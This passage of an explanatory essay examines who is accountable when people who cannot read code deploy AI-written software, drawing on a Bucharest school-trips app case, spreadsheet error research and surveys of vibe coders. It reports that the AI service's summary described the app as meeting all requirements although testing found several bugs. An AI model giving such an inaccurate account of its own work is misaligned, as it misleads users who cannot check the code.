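# Accountability when software authors cannot read the code their AI wrote

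## People who build software without reading code

People with no training in programming can now make working software by describing what they want to an AI system that writes the code. Many of them use these programs without being able to read the code. The person who asks the AI for a tool and puts it to use is the tool's author, even if they cannot read its code. Office workers have been in a similar position for decades with spreadsheets, which are also programs, though few of the people who build them think of them that way. AI lets such authors build a much wider range of tools. When one of these tools goes wrong, colleagues or customers will want somebody to answer for it, and it is unclear how much a person who cannot read the code can answer for.

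### A school-trips app from Bucharest

Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 at a school in Bucharest. She has a master's degree in educational management and no background in software development. Christian Mancas, of the mathematics and computer science department at Ovidius University, had always built the applications she needed. In 2026 she made one herself, for managing class trips, using Google AI Studio, which turns a written description into a running program. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes what she asked for and what the service produced.

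Her specification, written in Romanian, is exact about what a teacher knows. A class has between 10 and 27 students. Every student has a birth date after 2013 and is at least six years old at enrolment. Only students of a class can sign up for that class's trip, and the app must list those who have not paid by the day before. Her co-author added four technical requirements, including that a record may refer only to records that exist. AI Studio generated the app in about seven minutes, with a summary that described it as built to all the specified requirements. Publishing it on the web took about three more minutes.

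Testing took the two of them over 24 working hours. She tested the app's behaviour, while he examined the database tables, queries and backup file. Much of the app worked. It refused duplicate students, for example, and offered for enrolment only children who were old enough and not yet in a class that year. But it enforced the birth-date rule only in the pop-up calendar, so a user who typed the date could enter anything, including a future date. Correcting a student's birth date did not update the displayed age. The on-screen list of students who owed money included everyone who had signed up for a trip. In the table of trip totals, the headings were one column to the left of their figures. The testers could also change the date of a monastery trip to the year 1. A trip was supposed to fall in the class's year or the one after, but Mancas and Mancas left that rule out of the specification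 because they considered it trivial to infer, and AI Studio did not build it in.

A person who tries the right thing can see all of these faults on the screen, but not their causes. The app displays the SQL behind its queries (SQL is a language for querying databases), and Mancas and Mancas call this text "completely irrelevant for non-db developers". Yet a user would have to read that SQL to find the likely reason for the shifted headings, which is that the query fetches an internal trip number for which the heading row has no title.

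Neither of them seems to have looked at the rest of the code. They complain that they could not download the app, and they guess that its visible part is in Python. Google's guide to AI Studio describes a Code tab that displays the generated code, an option to export it as a file, and a default setup for web apps that uses React and Node.js, which are JavaScript technologies. They could therefore have looked at the code, though opening the tab would have changed little for Cristina Mancas.

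The article ends before any repair. The two planned to give AI Studio the full list of bugs and report on the new version in a later paper, so we don't know whether she could have fixed the app by prompting. The article also covers only one case, which used demonstration data. That case was easy in an important respect, because she worked with a database specialist, who built the same app by hand in four hours for comparison. A teacher working alone would have had only her own half of the testing.

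### How code normally reaches its users

Source code is the text, in a programming language, that determines what a program does. Deployment makes the program available to its users. In professional teams, other people usually check code before it is deployed. A programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, which must be approved before the change joins the main program. Someone other than the author first examines the change, which is called code review. Approval is a named person's decision that the change, or the whole tool, may go into use.

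The school-trips app was deployed without any of this. There was no pull request, and nobody had to approve anything before the app had a public address. That is normal for software that one person makes for their own use, and was long before AI.

### Names for people who program without being programmers

Researchers call people who build software without reading code end-user programmers. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines end-user programming by its purpose rather than by the programmer's skill. It is programming for the sake of the result, primarily for personal use. A teacher who builds a spreadsheet to work out grades is doing it, and so is a developer with decades of experience who writes a quick script to inspect some data.

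Under this definition, the activity changes as soon as the author intends others to use the program. Ko and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, because a program for five people differs little from one for fifty, but the demands on design and testing grow with the number of intended uses. They also note that code hacked together for a single purpose can spread unintentionally and end up with users who depend on it. The school-trips app was heading toward use by others from the start, because it was meant to solve a problem that Cristina Mancas shared with her colleagues.

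A citizen developer is an employee outside the IT department who builds applications that colleagues use. The term is associated with low-code platforms, which let people assemble an application from ready-made forms, tables and rules with little or no handwritten code. *Requirements are All You Need* (2024) dates "low code" to 2014, as a marketing label for end-user programming tools. The research firm Forrester now thinks the distinction between citizen and professional developers has collapsed. Its report *The Dawn of the Accidental Developer* adds people who ask an AI for help with a task and do not know that they are writing code. This category is useful, but the claim that the distinction has collapsed is less convincing, at least for accountability, because professional developers can still read the code to find out what it does.

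Vibe coding is the newest of these terms and the least consistently used. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined it in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed without reading it, pasting error messages back in until they went away, and letting the code grow beyond what he could easily follow. He wanted to "forget that the code even exists", and he recommended this only for throwaway weekend projects. Programmers soon began using the term more broadly. The software writer Martin Fowler, in *Vibe Coding* (2026), observes that many people now apply it to a different practice, in which the AI writes all the code but the programmer still reviews it and cares about its structure. He prefers to call that agentic programming but admits that the looser usage has caught on.

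*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources and defines vibe coding at two levels. In the minimal definition, a person describes what they want mainly in natural language, and a large language model (the kind of AI that generates text and code) writes and revises the program. The strict definition adds that the person reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves when run. The strict definition is the useful one for questions of accountability.

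Vibe coding, even in the strict sense, is not the same as being unable to read code, and the early research is mostly about people who can read it. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025), the first empirical study of the practice, analyzed about eight and a half hours of video of people thinking aloud as they vibe coded. Everyone in the videos had programming expertise. They skimmed the generated code, edited some of it by hand, and used their experience to decide when to take over from the AI. Cristina Mancas did not have those skills, so the findings may not apply to her.

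### How many there are

The best-known number is old. In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted 55 million "performers" of end-user programming in the United States by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005), in *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, found that the prediction rested on undocumented judgment. In *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* they also pointed out that it really counted people who used computers in businesses. Their own projections for American workplaces in 2012, built on data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, were these:

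| Group | Projected number, 2012 |
|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases at work | over 55 million |
| People who describe themselves as programmers | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | fewer than 3 million |

The 13 million self-described programmers are probably a safer figure to compare with the 3 million professionals than the often-repeated 55 million. The 55 million are potential end-user programmers, and many of them may never have written a formula. The smaller figure still means more than four self-described programmers for every professional.

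Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of people who build software with AI. The widely repeated ratio of four citizen developers to one professional in 2026 is a prediction by the head of a security vendor, reported in BetaNews' *Citizen developers dominate, the rise of AI, code as the new Latin*. Scaffidi and colleagues projected about the same ratio for 2012, so even if the prediction is right, it isn't evidence of a surge.

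*You don't have to be a developer to benefit from vibe coding* (Tudino, 2026) cites a survey of over 800 US employees who had already built or deployed tools, conducted by Zapier, which sells automation software. According to KRDO, a local news outlet reporting on what appears to be the same survey, 49% of the builders with no formal programming background had shipped four or more tools in the past year, and 56% were making something that customers or the public would see. The survey left out people who had built nothing, so it can't show how common such builders are, and Zapier has an interest in the trend. A less commercial survey suggests more modest use. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, 54 of them without programming training. Most of those 54 used it for hobbies and personal projects, and 28% used it for work, compared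 with 69% of the professionals. Still, if roughly half of the builders with no programming background in Zapier's sample are making tools for the public, many people have moved beyond end-user programming in Ko's sense without acquiring any of the skills that usually accompany that move.

### Three things "accountable" can mean

Suppose a school relies on the trip totals, reads a figure under the wrong heading and books a coach that is too small. Calling the author accountable could then mean that she has to explain what happened, put it right, or pay for it.

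Political scientists have worked out the explaining sense of accountability most fully. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An author who cannot read code can explain a fair amount of her conduct by producing her specification and saying what she tested and why she thought it enough. But if the forum, here perhaps the head teacher, asks why the headings had moved, she can confirm that they moved but cannot explain why.

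Whether authors who cannot read code can put faults right is harder to judge. They can ask the AI for a repair, and it will often work, but they will have difficulty knowing what else has changed. Fowler warns that a request to improve one part of a program can introduce errors in parts that should not have changed. The author would have to test the whole app again after each repair, and in the Bucharest case the first round of testing took two people more than 24 hours.

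A person can have to pay compensation or a fine, or lose their job, over a software fault without understanding the code. Google's guide makes the owner of an app, who may never have seen the Code tab, responsible for the app's behaviour and all the data it handles. Whether a court would agree is a question of liability law. An organization can easily arrange for someone to face these consequences and then find, after the damage, that nobody can explain or repair the fault.

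As early as 1996, Helen Nissenbaum argued that handing important functions over to computer systems was eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) extends her argument to machine learning.

### Approval by people who cannot inspect

Organizations usually handle all three duties at once by requiring a signed approval, which is supposed to mean that a competent person reviewed the change and was satisfied. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which surveys 239 software practitioners, states the underlying assumption that an identifiable human is responsible for each change and can understand, explain and maintain it. The practitioners said they wanted clear statements of ownership for AI-written changes, though the survey records their stated intentions rather than their behavior.

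Code review also spreads responsibility around a team. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) raises the concern that AI tools take over part of the evaluation but cannot bear any of the responsibility, and that it may become less clear who has the authority to judge a change, even though humans remain formally accountable. Simon Willison, one of the experienced programmers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), complains of junior engineers who submit huge untested pull requests and expect reviewers to do the rest. This abuses the review system, but the reviewer can still send the change back and tell the author to read it. That doesn't help if the author is a primary school teacher who cannot read code.

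This is why it matters whether an author *did not* read the code or *cannot*. The same collection includes developers who can. Armin Ronacher still reviews every line and says the responsibility is his. Another developer watches the code stream past, looks at key parts and admits that "most code I don't read". He is taking a risk, but if something breaks he can go back and read the code, and an employer who had told him to read it beforehand could fairly blame him for not doing so. The same instruction would not help an author who cannot read code, and it would be odd to blame her for ignoring it. In her case it is better to ask who allowed the tool into use, and on what evidence. Stronger warnings would not solve the problem either, because Fawzy and colleagues found that people with and without training held much the same view of the weaknesses of AI-written code but differed in their ability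 to address them.

The line between authors who cannot read code and those who can but don't is not perfectly sharp. Karpathy is an expert at reading code, but his own project outgrew what he could follow without spending a long time reading it. With enough generated code and too little time, an author who could read it in principle is not much better placed than one who could not. The ability to read code can also be partial. If asked to approve the school-trips app, Cristina Mancas could have vouched for the screens she had tried, and Christian Mancas for the tables and queries, but neither could have vouched for the remaining code without first opening it.

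## What spreadsheets showed about errors and checking

Researchers have been counting mistakes in spreadsheets since the 1980s, so there is a lot of evidence about how end-user programmers go wrong with formulas. The people in these studies had a big advantage over Cristina Mancas because they could read the formula in any cell, and they had often written it themselves. Most of their spreadsheets still contained errors, and people who looked for them missed a large share.

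### How often people make mistakes

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii's business school, ran many of the experiments and has spent decades collecting other people's. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts the error rate, meaning the share of actions, cells or lines of code that contain a mistake, at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. Across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for various tasks, an average of 3.9% of cells contained errors. Professional programmers have similar error rates before testing, with averages of 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections from industry.

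Researchers know the right answers in a laboratory experiment, but inspectors of working spreadsheets don't and can count only the errors they find. They found errors in 94% of the 85 intensively inspected working spreadsheets that Panko tallies. Commercial auditing firms did most of these inspections. Companies probably don't pay for days of inspection unless a spreadsheet is large or important, so the figure may not describe the average office spreadsheet.

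The error rate also depends on what the inspectors count. An older tally in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but 273 of the 367 came from one audit that reported only errors large enough to require additional tax. A high threshold doesn't always produce a low rate, though. Two accounting firms examined 45 of the 85 spreadsheets in the later tally. One counted only results off by at least 5%, the other only "major errors", and both found that 91% of the spreadsheets failed.

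### From wrong cells to a wrong final figure

An error rate of 3.9% sounds tolerable until many cells feed into one result. Suppose a final figure depends on *n* cells, and each cell has the same probability *e* of being wrong, regardless of whether the others are. Any one cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. All of them are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore

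1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Error rate per cell | Final figure depends on 25 cells | Final figure depends on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (laboratory average) | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The lower rate is roughly the best that professional software teams achieve. According to Panko, errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines of code even after several stages of testing. Many spreadsheets also have far more than 100 cells. The average model in one survey he cites had 6,000, although not all of those would feed into a single figure.

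The formula assumes that errors are independent, and its predictions roughly fit the results of one small exercise. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes a task in which students work out a bid for building a wall, with 25 cells in the model solution. When 102 undergraduates did it, 2.2% of their cells were wrong. The formula predicts that 43% of their spreadsheets would contain an error, and 35% did. When 168 other students did it, 2.1% of their cells were wrong. The formula predicts that 41% of their spreadsheets would contain an error, and 42% did.

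The formula will fit worse on large working spreadsheets. Errors cluster, because some people are more careful and some spreadsheets are messier than others. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more spreadsheets with no errors than the formula predicts. Copying also breaks the assumption that errors are independent. If someone writes a cell formula once and copies it down 500 rows, all 500 are likely to be right or wrong together, so it makes more sense to count distinct cell formulas. The error formula also assumes that every error changes the final figure, which is often false.

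### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

The wall exercise illustrates the three types of error that Panko distinguishes. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, and benefits add 20% to wages. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, and lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot. Adding 30% for profit brings the bid to $1,684.80.

A student who types 30 feet instead of 20 makes a mechanical error, a slip in typing or in pointing to a cell. A student who adds the 30% to the rock but not to the labor makes a logic error, in which the calculation itself is wrong. A student who forgets that there are two workers makes an omission error and bids $1,310.40, which looks as reasonable as the right answer.

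The shares of the three types vary a lot between tasks. In three sets of student spreadsheets that Panko reports, logic errors made up 28% to 45% of the total, mechanical errors 3% to 41%, and omissions 21% to 53%. The highest share of omissions came from the wall exercise, where students lost track of the number of workers, days or hours.

People also notice some kinds of error much more often than others. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1984 study by Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. About six in ten of their mistakes were in carrying out a step, such as a miscalculation, and the students caught 83% of those without prompting. Skipped steps were only 9% of the mistakes, but the students caught none of them, so skipped steps made up 29% of the errors that remained. A skipped step is harder to notice than a miscalculation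 because it leaves nothing on the page to check.

### What inspectors find

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Panko puts this detection rate at 20% to 40% for one person inspecting program code. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) gives 40% to 60% for software engineers. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but on either estimate a lone inspector misses at least 40% of the errors on average.

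If 3.9% of a spreadsheet's cells are wrong, an inspection that finds 60% of the errors leaves about 1.6% wrong, and a figure that depends on 100 cells still has about a 79% chance of being wrong. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would take four inspections, each catching 60% of the remaining errors.

Even four rounds is optimistic, because the errors that survive one inspection tend to be hard to find. Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, to find them. They found 37% of the errors, and 42% of the participants missed even the most visible one. Only 8% noticed a faulty counting formula, 6% a faulty lookup (a formula that fetches a value from a table) and 2% a date problem.

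Planted errors may not resemble real ones, since people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students, each checking one spreadsheet, found 54 of the 97, or 56%. They found 69% of execution slips and 48% of planning errors, in which the student building the spreadsheet had the wrong idea before typing anything.

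Auditing software did much worse. Five students ran Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial tool called Spreadsheet Professional on the same spreadsheets. They already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether the software had usefully flagged each one. They counted five useful flags out of 970 chances, probably because 84% of the errors were planning errors. If someone adds two cells that they should have multiplied, the result is still a valid formula, and software that has only the formula cannot detect the mistake.

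The software had one disadvantage in this test, because the students didn't use its function for mapping a spreadsheet's structure. When Stephen Powell and his colleagues at Dartmouth audited 50 working spreadsheets, maps and automatic tests revealed about 80% of the errors they found. Aurigemma and Panko reply that those auditors spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and may have missed many of the errors that software cannot flag. Nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed, so we can't tell from this comparison how good the tools are.

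### Working in groups

One way to catch more errors is to add inspectors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If each person's misses had been independent, three people should have found about 95% together (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to overlook the same errors, although groups can also lose findings in discussion.

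Groups reduced errors more when they built the spreadsheet together. Panko and Richard Halverson asked 80 students to build spreadsheets projecting a company's income over two years. Of the 35 students who worked alone, 86% produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of the 15 groups of three. Panko and Halverson (2001), in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, report that the groups made 78% fewer errors than the individuals. They also found that the groups that worked most smoothly and were most satisfied with their work were more likely than the others to make errors.

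The 27% is four groups out of 15, which is too few to rely on. The same researchers found a much smaller benefit in an earlier experiment, where 79% of individuals, 78% of pairs and 64% of groups of four made errors. According to *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko, 1996), those groups were best at preventing omissions and logic errors that are obvious once pointed out. They were not good at preventing what the researchers called Cassandra errors, where one member can warn the others and be ignored. Mechanical errors tended to happen too quickly for the other members to notice.

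### Confidence and experience

After the income exercise, Panko asked the students to estimate the chance that their own spreadsheet contained an error. Those who had worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Members of groups estimated 13%, but the actual rate was 27%. When he showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

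Panko's explanation is that people notice the errors they fix but don't know how many remain, so fixing errors makes them more confident. In a second experiment, 55 students estimated the chance of an error at 49% on average before building the spreadsheets and 38% afterward. Experience won't correct this unless it comes with feedback. Expert bridge players analyze every hand and judge their own accuracy well, while blackjack dealers, who have no reason to analyze the hands they deal, judge theirs no better than lay people do. Spreadsheet users rarely get such feedback. Aurigemma and Panko point out that a programming error often causes a crash, but a spreadsheet error usually produces a wrong number, which people may not recognize as wrong.

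People also seem to misunderstand how the chance of error compounds across cells. The students in the second experiment put the chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5%. At that rate, a 42-cell spreadsheet would have a 99.6% chance of containing an error, but none of their average estimates for a whole spreadsheet came near that. Another study found that people trusted long, well-formatted spreadsheets more than short or badly formatted ones, even though a longer spreadsheet has more cells that could be wrong.

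Warnings helped a little. Panko told some of the students what share of earlier participants had made errors. Seven of the 28 students he warned (25%) got both of their spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27 (7%). With so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and three-quarters of those warned still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

Panko's summary slightly overstates the evidence on experience. In the wall exercise, 35% of undergraduates made an error, as did 35% of MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets and 24% of those with a lot. He reports no significant difference. But the experienced group had only 17 people, and their error rate per cell was half that of the undergraduates (1.1% against 2.2%). In other fields too, novices usually seem to make no more than twice as many errors as experienced people. Halving the error rate is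 worthwhile, but a 100-cell calculation is still very likely to be wrong.

Experience doesn't reliably make people better at finding errors. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, experienced users inspected a spreadsheet faster than novices but found no more errors. A later study, however, found that developers from industry caught more formula errors than students.

### How much the errors matter

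Panko's figures are mostly counts of errors and show less about their effects. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) measured those effects in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*. They audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organizations and asked each spreadsheet's builder whether each suspicious item was an error. Then they corrected the errors and recorded how much the results changed.

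Of the 25 spreadsheets, nine had no confirmed errors. The other 16 had 117 between them, but 47 of those had no effect on any number, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell and that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Only 11 spreadsheets had an error that changed a number, and most of these errors changed the result by less than 10%. But one changed a result by over $100 million, and four changed a result by more than 100%.

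This is a useful corrective to the 94%, though it probably understates the problem. Volunteers chose which spreadsheet to submit, and the researchers had asked them for ones they understood well. An error that has no effect today can also have one later. For example, a formula that refers to the wrong cell gives the right answer only while that cell and the correct one hold the same value.

The disagreement between Panko and Powell is smaller than it looks. Panko himself says that errors bad enough to be "show stoppers" occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues add that the quality of a spreadsheet had little to do with what was at stake. One of the best they saw scheduled doctors and nurses in a medical practice, where a mistake would have been easy to catch and done little harm. Some of the worst calculated tax liabilities in the billions for a financial firm.

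They also found large differences between organizations. All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were free of errors, while two from another organization contained 66 of the 117 errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) suggests that the consulting company must have had a serious software engineering process. That is a guess. Powell and colleagues credit highly educated employees and a culture that demanded excellence. Whatever the explanation, the company's results show that people can build working spreadsheets in which careful auditors find nothing wrong.

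### Three public failures

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries with government debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since the Second World War. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan in the US House of Representatives cited their paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the data Reinhart and Rogoff had put online. They found out why after the two economists sent them the working spreadsheet. A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

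In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accept this error and calculate that it lowered the high-debt figure by 0.3 percentage points. Herndon and colleagues put the correct figure at 2.2% growth, so most of the gap between that and the original figure has other causes, mainly which years to include and how to weight each country. Reinhart and Rogoff dispute much of that criticism. Even in their own corrections, the figure is 1.0% or 2.0% depending on which data they use for New Zealand. The spreadsheet error therefore mattered less than choices that an inspector could not have judged right or wrong by reading the formulas.

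In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on complex financial bets known as the London Whale trades. The office that made them had a new spreadsheet-based model for Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. One step was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every result was half what it should have been. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, for example, the model would calculate a change of 9% instead of 18%. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report found that the error lowered the Value at Risk figure.

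The bad formula made the portfolio look safer than it was, and the people best placed to notice had little reason to look. Senate investigators blamed high-risk trades that executives failed to catch despite numerous red flags, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* (2013). According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the model's developer operated it himself at the portfolio manager's request, with untested components and data that someone had to upload by hand every day.

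In the autumn of 2020, positive Covid-19 results in England went missing because of Excel's row limit, not a wrong formula. Public Health England used Excel files to move the results into its central systems. As testing grew, some files reached the maximum number of rows, and the remaining cases were left out. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, put the number at 15,841 cases between September 25 and October 2, or about 15% to 20% of all cases in England at the time. The people affected received their own results, but contact tracers did not get their names on time. By the morning of October 5, according to Digital Health, tracers had contacted only 51% of them. The process had worked until there was too much data, so a check with a small file would have found nothing wrong.

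### Which findings apply to AI-written code

The compounding formula is arithmetic, so it applies to any software. If a result depends on hundreds of lines of code, the error rate per line has to be very low for the result to be reliable, whoever or whatever wrote them. But the 3.9% is a human error rate. Panko attributes human error rates to the limits of our attention and memory, and there is no reason to assume that an AI has the same limits. An AI may make fewer errors or more, and probably a different mix of them. It is also doubtful that its errors are independent. If an AI misreads a rule, it could repeat the mistake everywhere the rule applies, and other authors who use the same AI could get the same mistake in their own tools.

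Omissions are likely to persist, because a person still has to describe what the tool should do. In the Bucharest app, for example, the rule about a trip's year was missing from both the specification and the code, so even a perfect comparison of the two would not have revealed the problem. Someone who knows how school trips work would have had to notice it, and people are bad at spotting omissions.

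The detection rates should serve only as a rough guide to what a qualified colleague could achieve, because the people in these studies could read the formulas they were checking. A spreadsheet also shows the result of each step in its own cell, so even someone who ignores the formulas can partly follow a calculation. In an app like the one for school trips, most of the intermediate steps are hidden.

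Overconfidence is harder to predict. Someone who pastes error messages back into an AI until they stop appearing sees problems get fixed, and seeing this made Panko's students more confident. People might also trust a polished interface, as they trusted well-formatted spreadsheets. But Panko's students were judging their own work. An author who knows that an AI wrote the code might be warier of it, or might trust it more than anything she could have made herself. The spreadsheet experiments can't settle which.

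## What non-programmers catch and miss in AI-written software

An author who can't read code can check what an AI has built only by reading the AI's explanation or running the program. Researchers have recently begun to study how well each method works. Both reveal some faults. But a program can do everything its users ask and still give their data to strangers, and an author who only reads explanations and clicks through screens is unlikely to notice.

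### Judging an explanation of the code

For people who can't read the code, the nearest equivalent of the spreadsheet inspection experiments is a pair of small surveys. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited people in marketing, sales and business development in the US and UK. All had a degree and used marketing data at work at least monthly, and none had professional experience in programming or data science. Most already used tools like ChatGPT to analyze data daily or weekly.

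In the first survey, ten people judged an AI's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. For each question, Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in plain language. The participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu corrected by hand any explanations that did not describe the code accurately, so the participants had an easier job than most real users, who have to rely on the AI's uncorrected explanations.

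Virk and Liu also tried to rule out overconfidence. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI's methods or results often contain mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, then list its shortcomings. The three who did best would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the participants didn't catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad business decision were noticed by nobody. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed, though doing so takes no knowledge of statistics. Another task asked for the reasons behind sudden peaks in sales, and most of these marketing and sales people missed that the AI had ignored holidays. When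 the task was to maximize sales, the AI kept every input within the range already in the data, so it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody objected.

Participants caught omissions least often, as in the older studies of human error, and were better at flagging faulty logic. In the task that asked the AI to add variables that would help predict sales, no participant named the variables it should have added.

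Participants with no technical background found a varied set of real flaws, and 72% of the flaws they identified involved technical content, which is more than one might expect. But some of their objections were wrong. One manager wanted to use more data to test a model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Other participants could not judge what they were reading. The AI reported the accuracy of one sales forecast as a mean squared error of about 134 million, and a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

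The second survey, with 18 new participants, tested two ways of making the explanations easier to criticize. Virk and Liu divided every explanation into clearly separated steps, and in half of the explanations they also listed two alternatives to each step. Nine people judged each version of each task. Eight of the nine who saw the steps alone noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

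The improvement from five in ten to eight in nine is encouraging but could easily be luck. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the steps had no effect. The second survey also used new AI answers, so the layout was not the only change. People who saw the alternatives found more flaws in four of the eight tasks and fewer in three. Most of the extra flaws had nothing to do with the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest that seeing them may have just made people think harder. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

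A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but we still don't know whether people would catch the rest. The participants might also have done better with data from their own companies, where a missing holiday season would be more obvious. They could only read, whereas someone who can run a tool can also enter a different price and discover that it ignores every price except $1,000.

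### Who checks without being told to

Virk and Liu paid people to look for mistakes, while Fawzy and colleagues asked people who vibe code what they normally do. Their 162 respondents fall into three groups of 54: non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and about 45% of the novices said they often do. Non-developers tended to report checking less often, and they were the only group in which anyone reported never checking.

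Somewhat reassuringly, the people who check least are also the least likely to use vibe coding at work (27.8% of non-developers and 31.5% of novices, compared with 68.5% of professionals). But nine of the 54 non-developers said they used it at work for production tasks, meaning things that somebody relies on.

The typical non-developer and the typical professional both agreed that they carefully test or review AI-generated code before using it. But when something broke, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of looking for the cause. They also tended to agree that they sometimes give up because they can't understand the code, while professionals tended to disagree. So a non-developer and a professional may both truthfully say that they test with care, even though only the professional can follow up on what the test reveals.

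Fawzy and colleagues found that the differences between groups were no longer significant once they accounted for how long people had been vibe coding and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI. People who coded more without AI checked more often. This suggests that practice matters more than job title, but the survey can't separate the two very well, because 46% of the non-developers never code without AI.

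These findings are self-reported, and respondents may exaggerate how careful they are. The grouping by programming experience is also a little unstable. The researchers asked about experience twice, four weeks apart, and 25 of the 96 people whose answers they could match gave a different answer the second time, although only one moved between non-developer and professional. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by the same team, drew on firsthand accounts of vibe coding from 101 informal sources. It found that skipping tests, trusting the output uncritically and asking the AI to check its own work were all widespread. People who write about their experiences online aren't a representative sample either, but they weren't answering a question about how careful they were.

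### Which skills help

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, gave 100 students in Zurich three small web applications to build by prompting. One task was to copy a sample application, another was to add a feature, and the third was to build an application with no familiar purpose, which they had to describe feature by feature. The students never saw any code. A grader who didn't know whose work it was scored how well each feature worked.

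Students who did better on a computer science test built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), and so did students who wrote better essays (0.29). Some of this reflects general reasoning ability. After the researchers controlled for it, the correlation was 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing, and the writing correlation was no longer statistically significant. The code was hidden, so the computer science students can't have benefited from reading it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science training may have taught these students to break a problem into parts and specify what each part should do.

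The two skills together accounted for only about 21% of the variation in scores, so neither comes close to guaranteeing a good score. Frequent use of language models didn't seem to help, and students who reported more of it did slightly worse. The study is a limited guide to how Cristina Mancas would do, because every student had taken at least an introductory computer science course. The grader scored only what the applications visibly did, so a student could have earned full marks for an application with a serious security hole.

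### Faults that normal use doesn't reveal

Many faults in AI-written software are visible to anyone who takes the right action at the right moment. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web applications over four rounds of prompts, and checked every version against a list of expectations. They found 23 distinct failures in applications that seemed to work. For example, the image galleries from all three systems stored the position of each favorite picture instead of the picture itself, so different pictures could appear as favorites after a reload.

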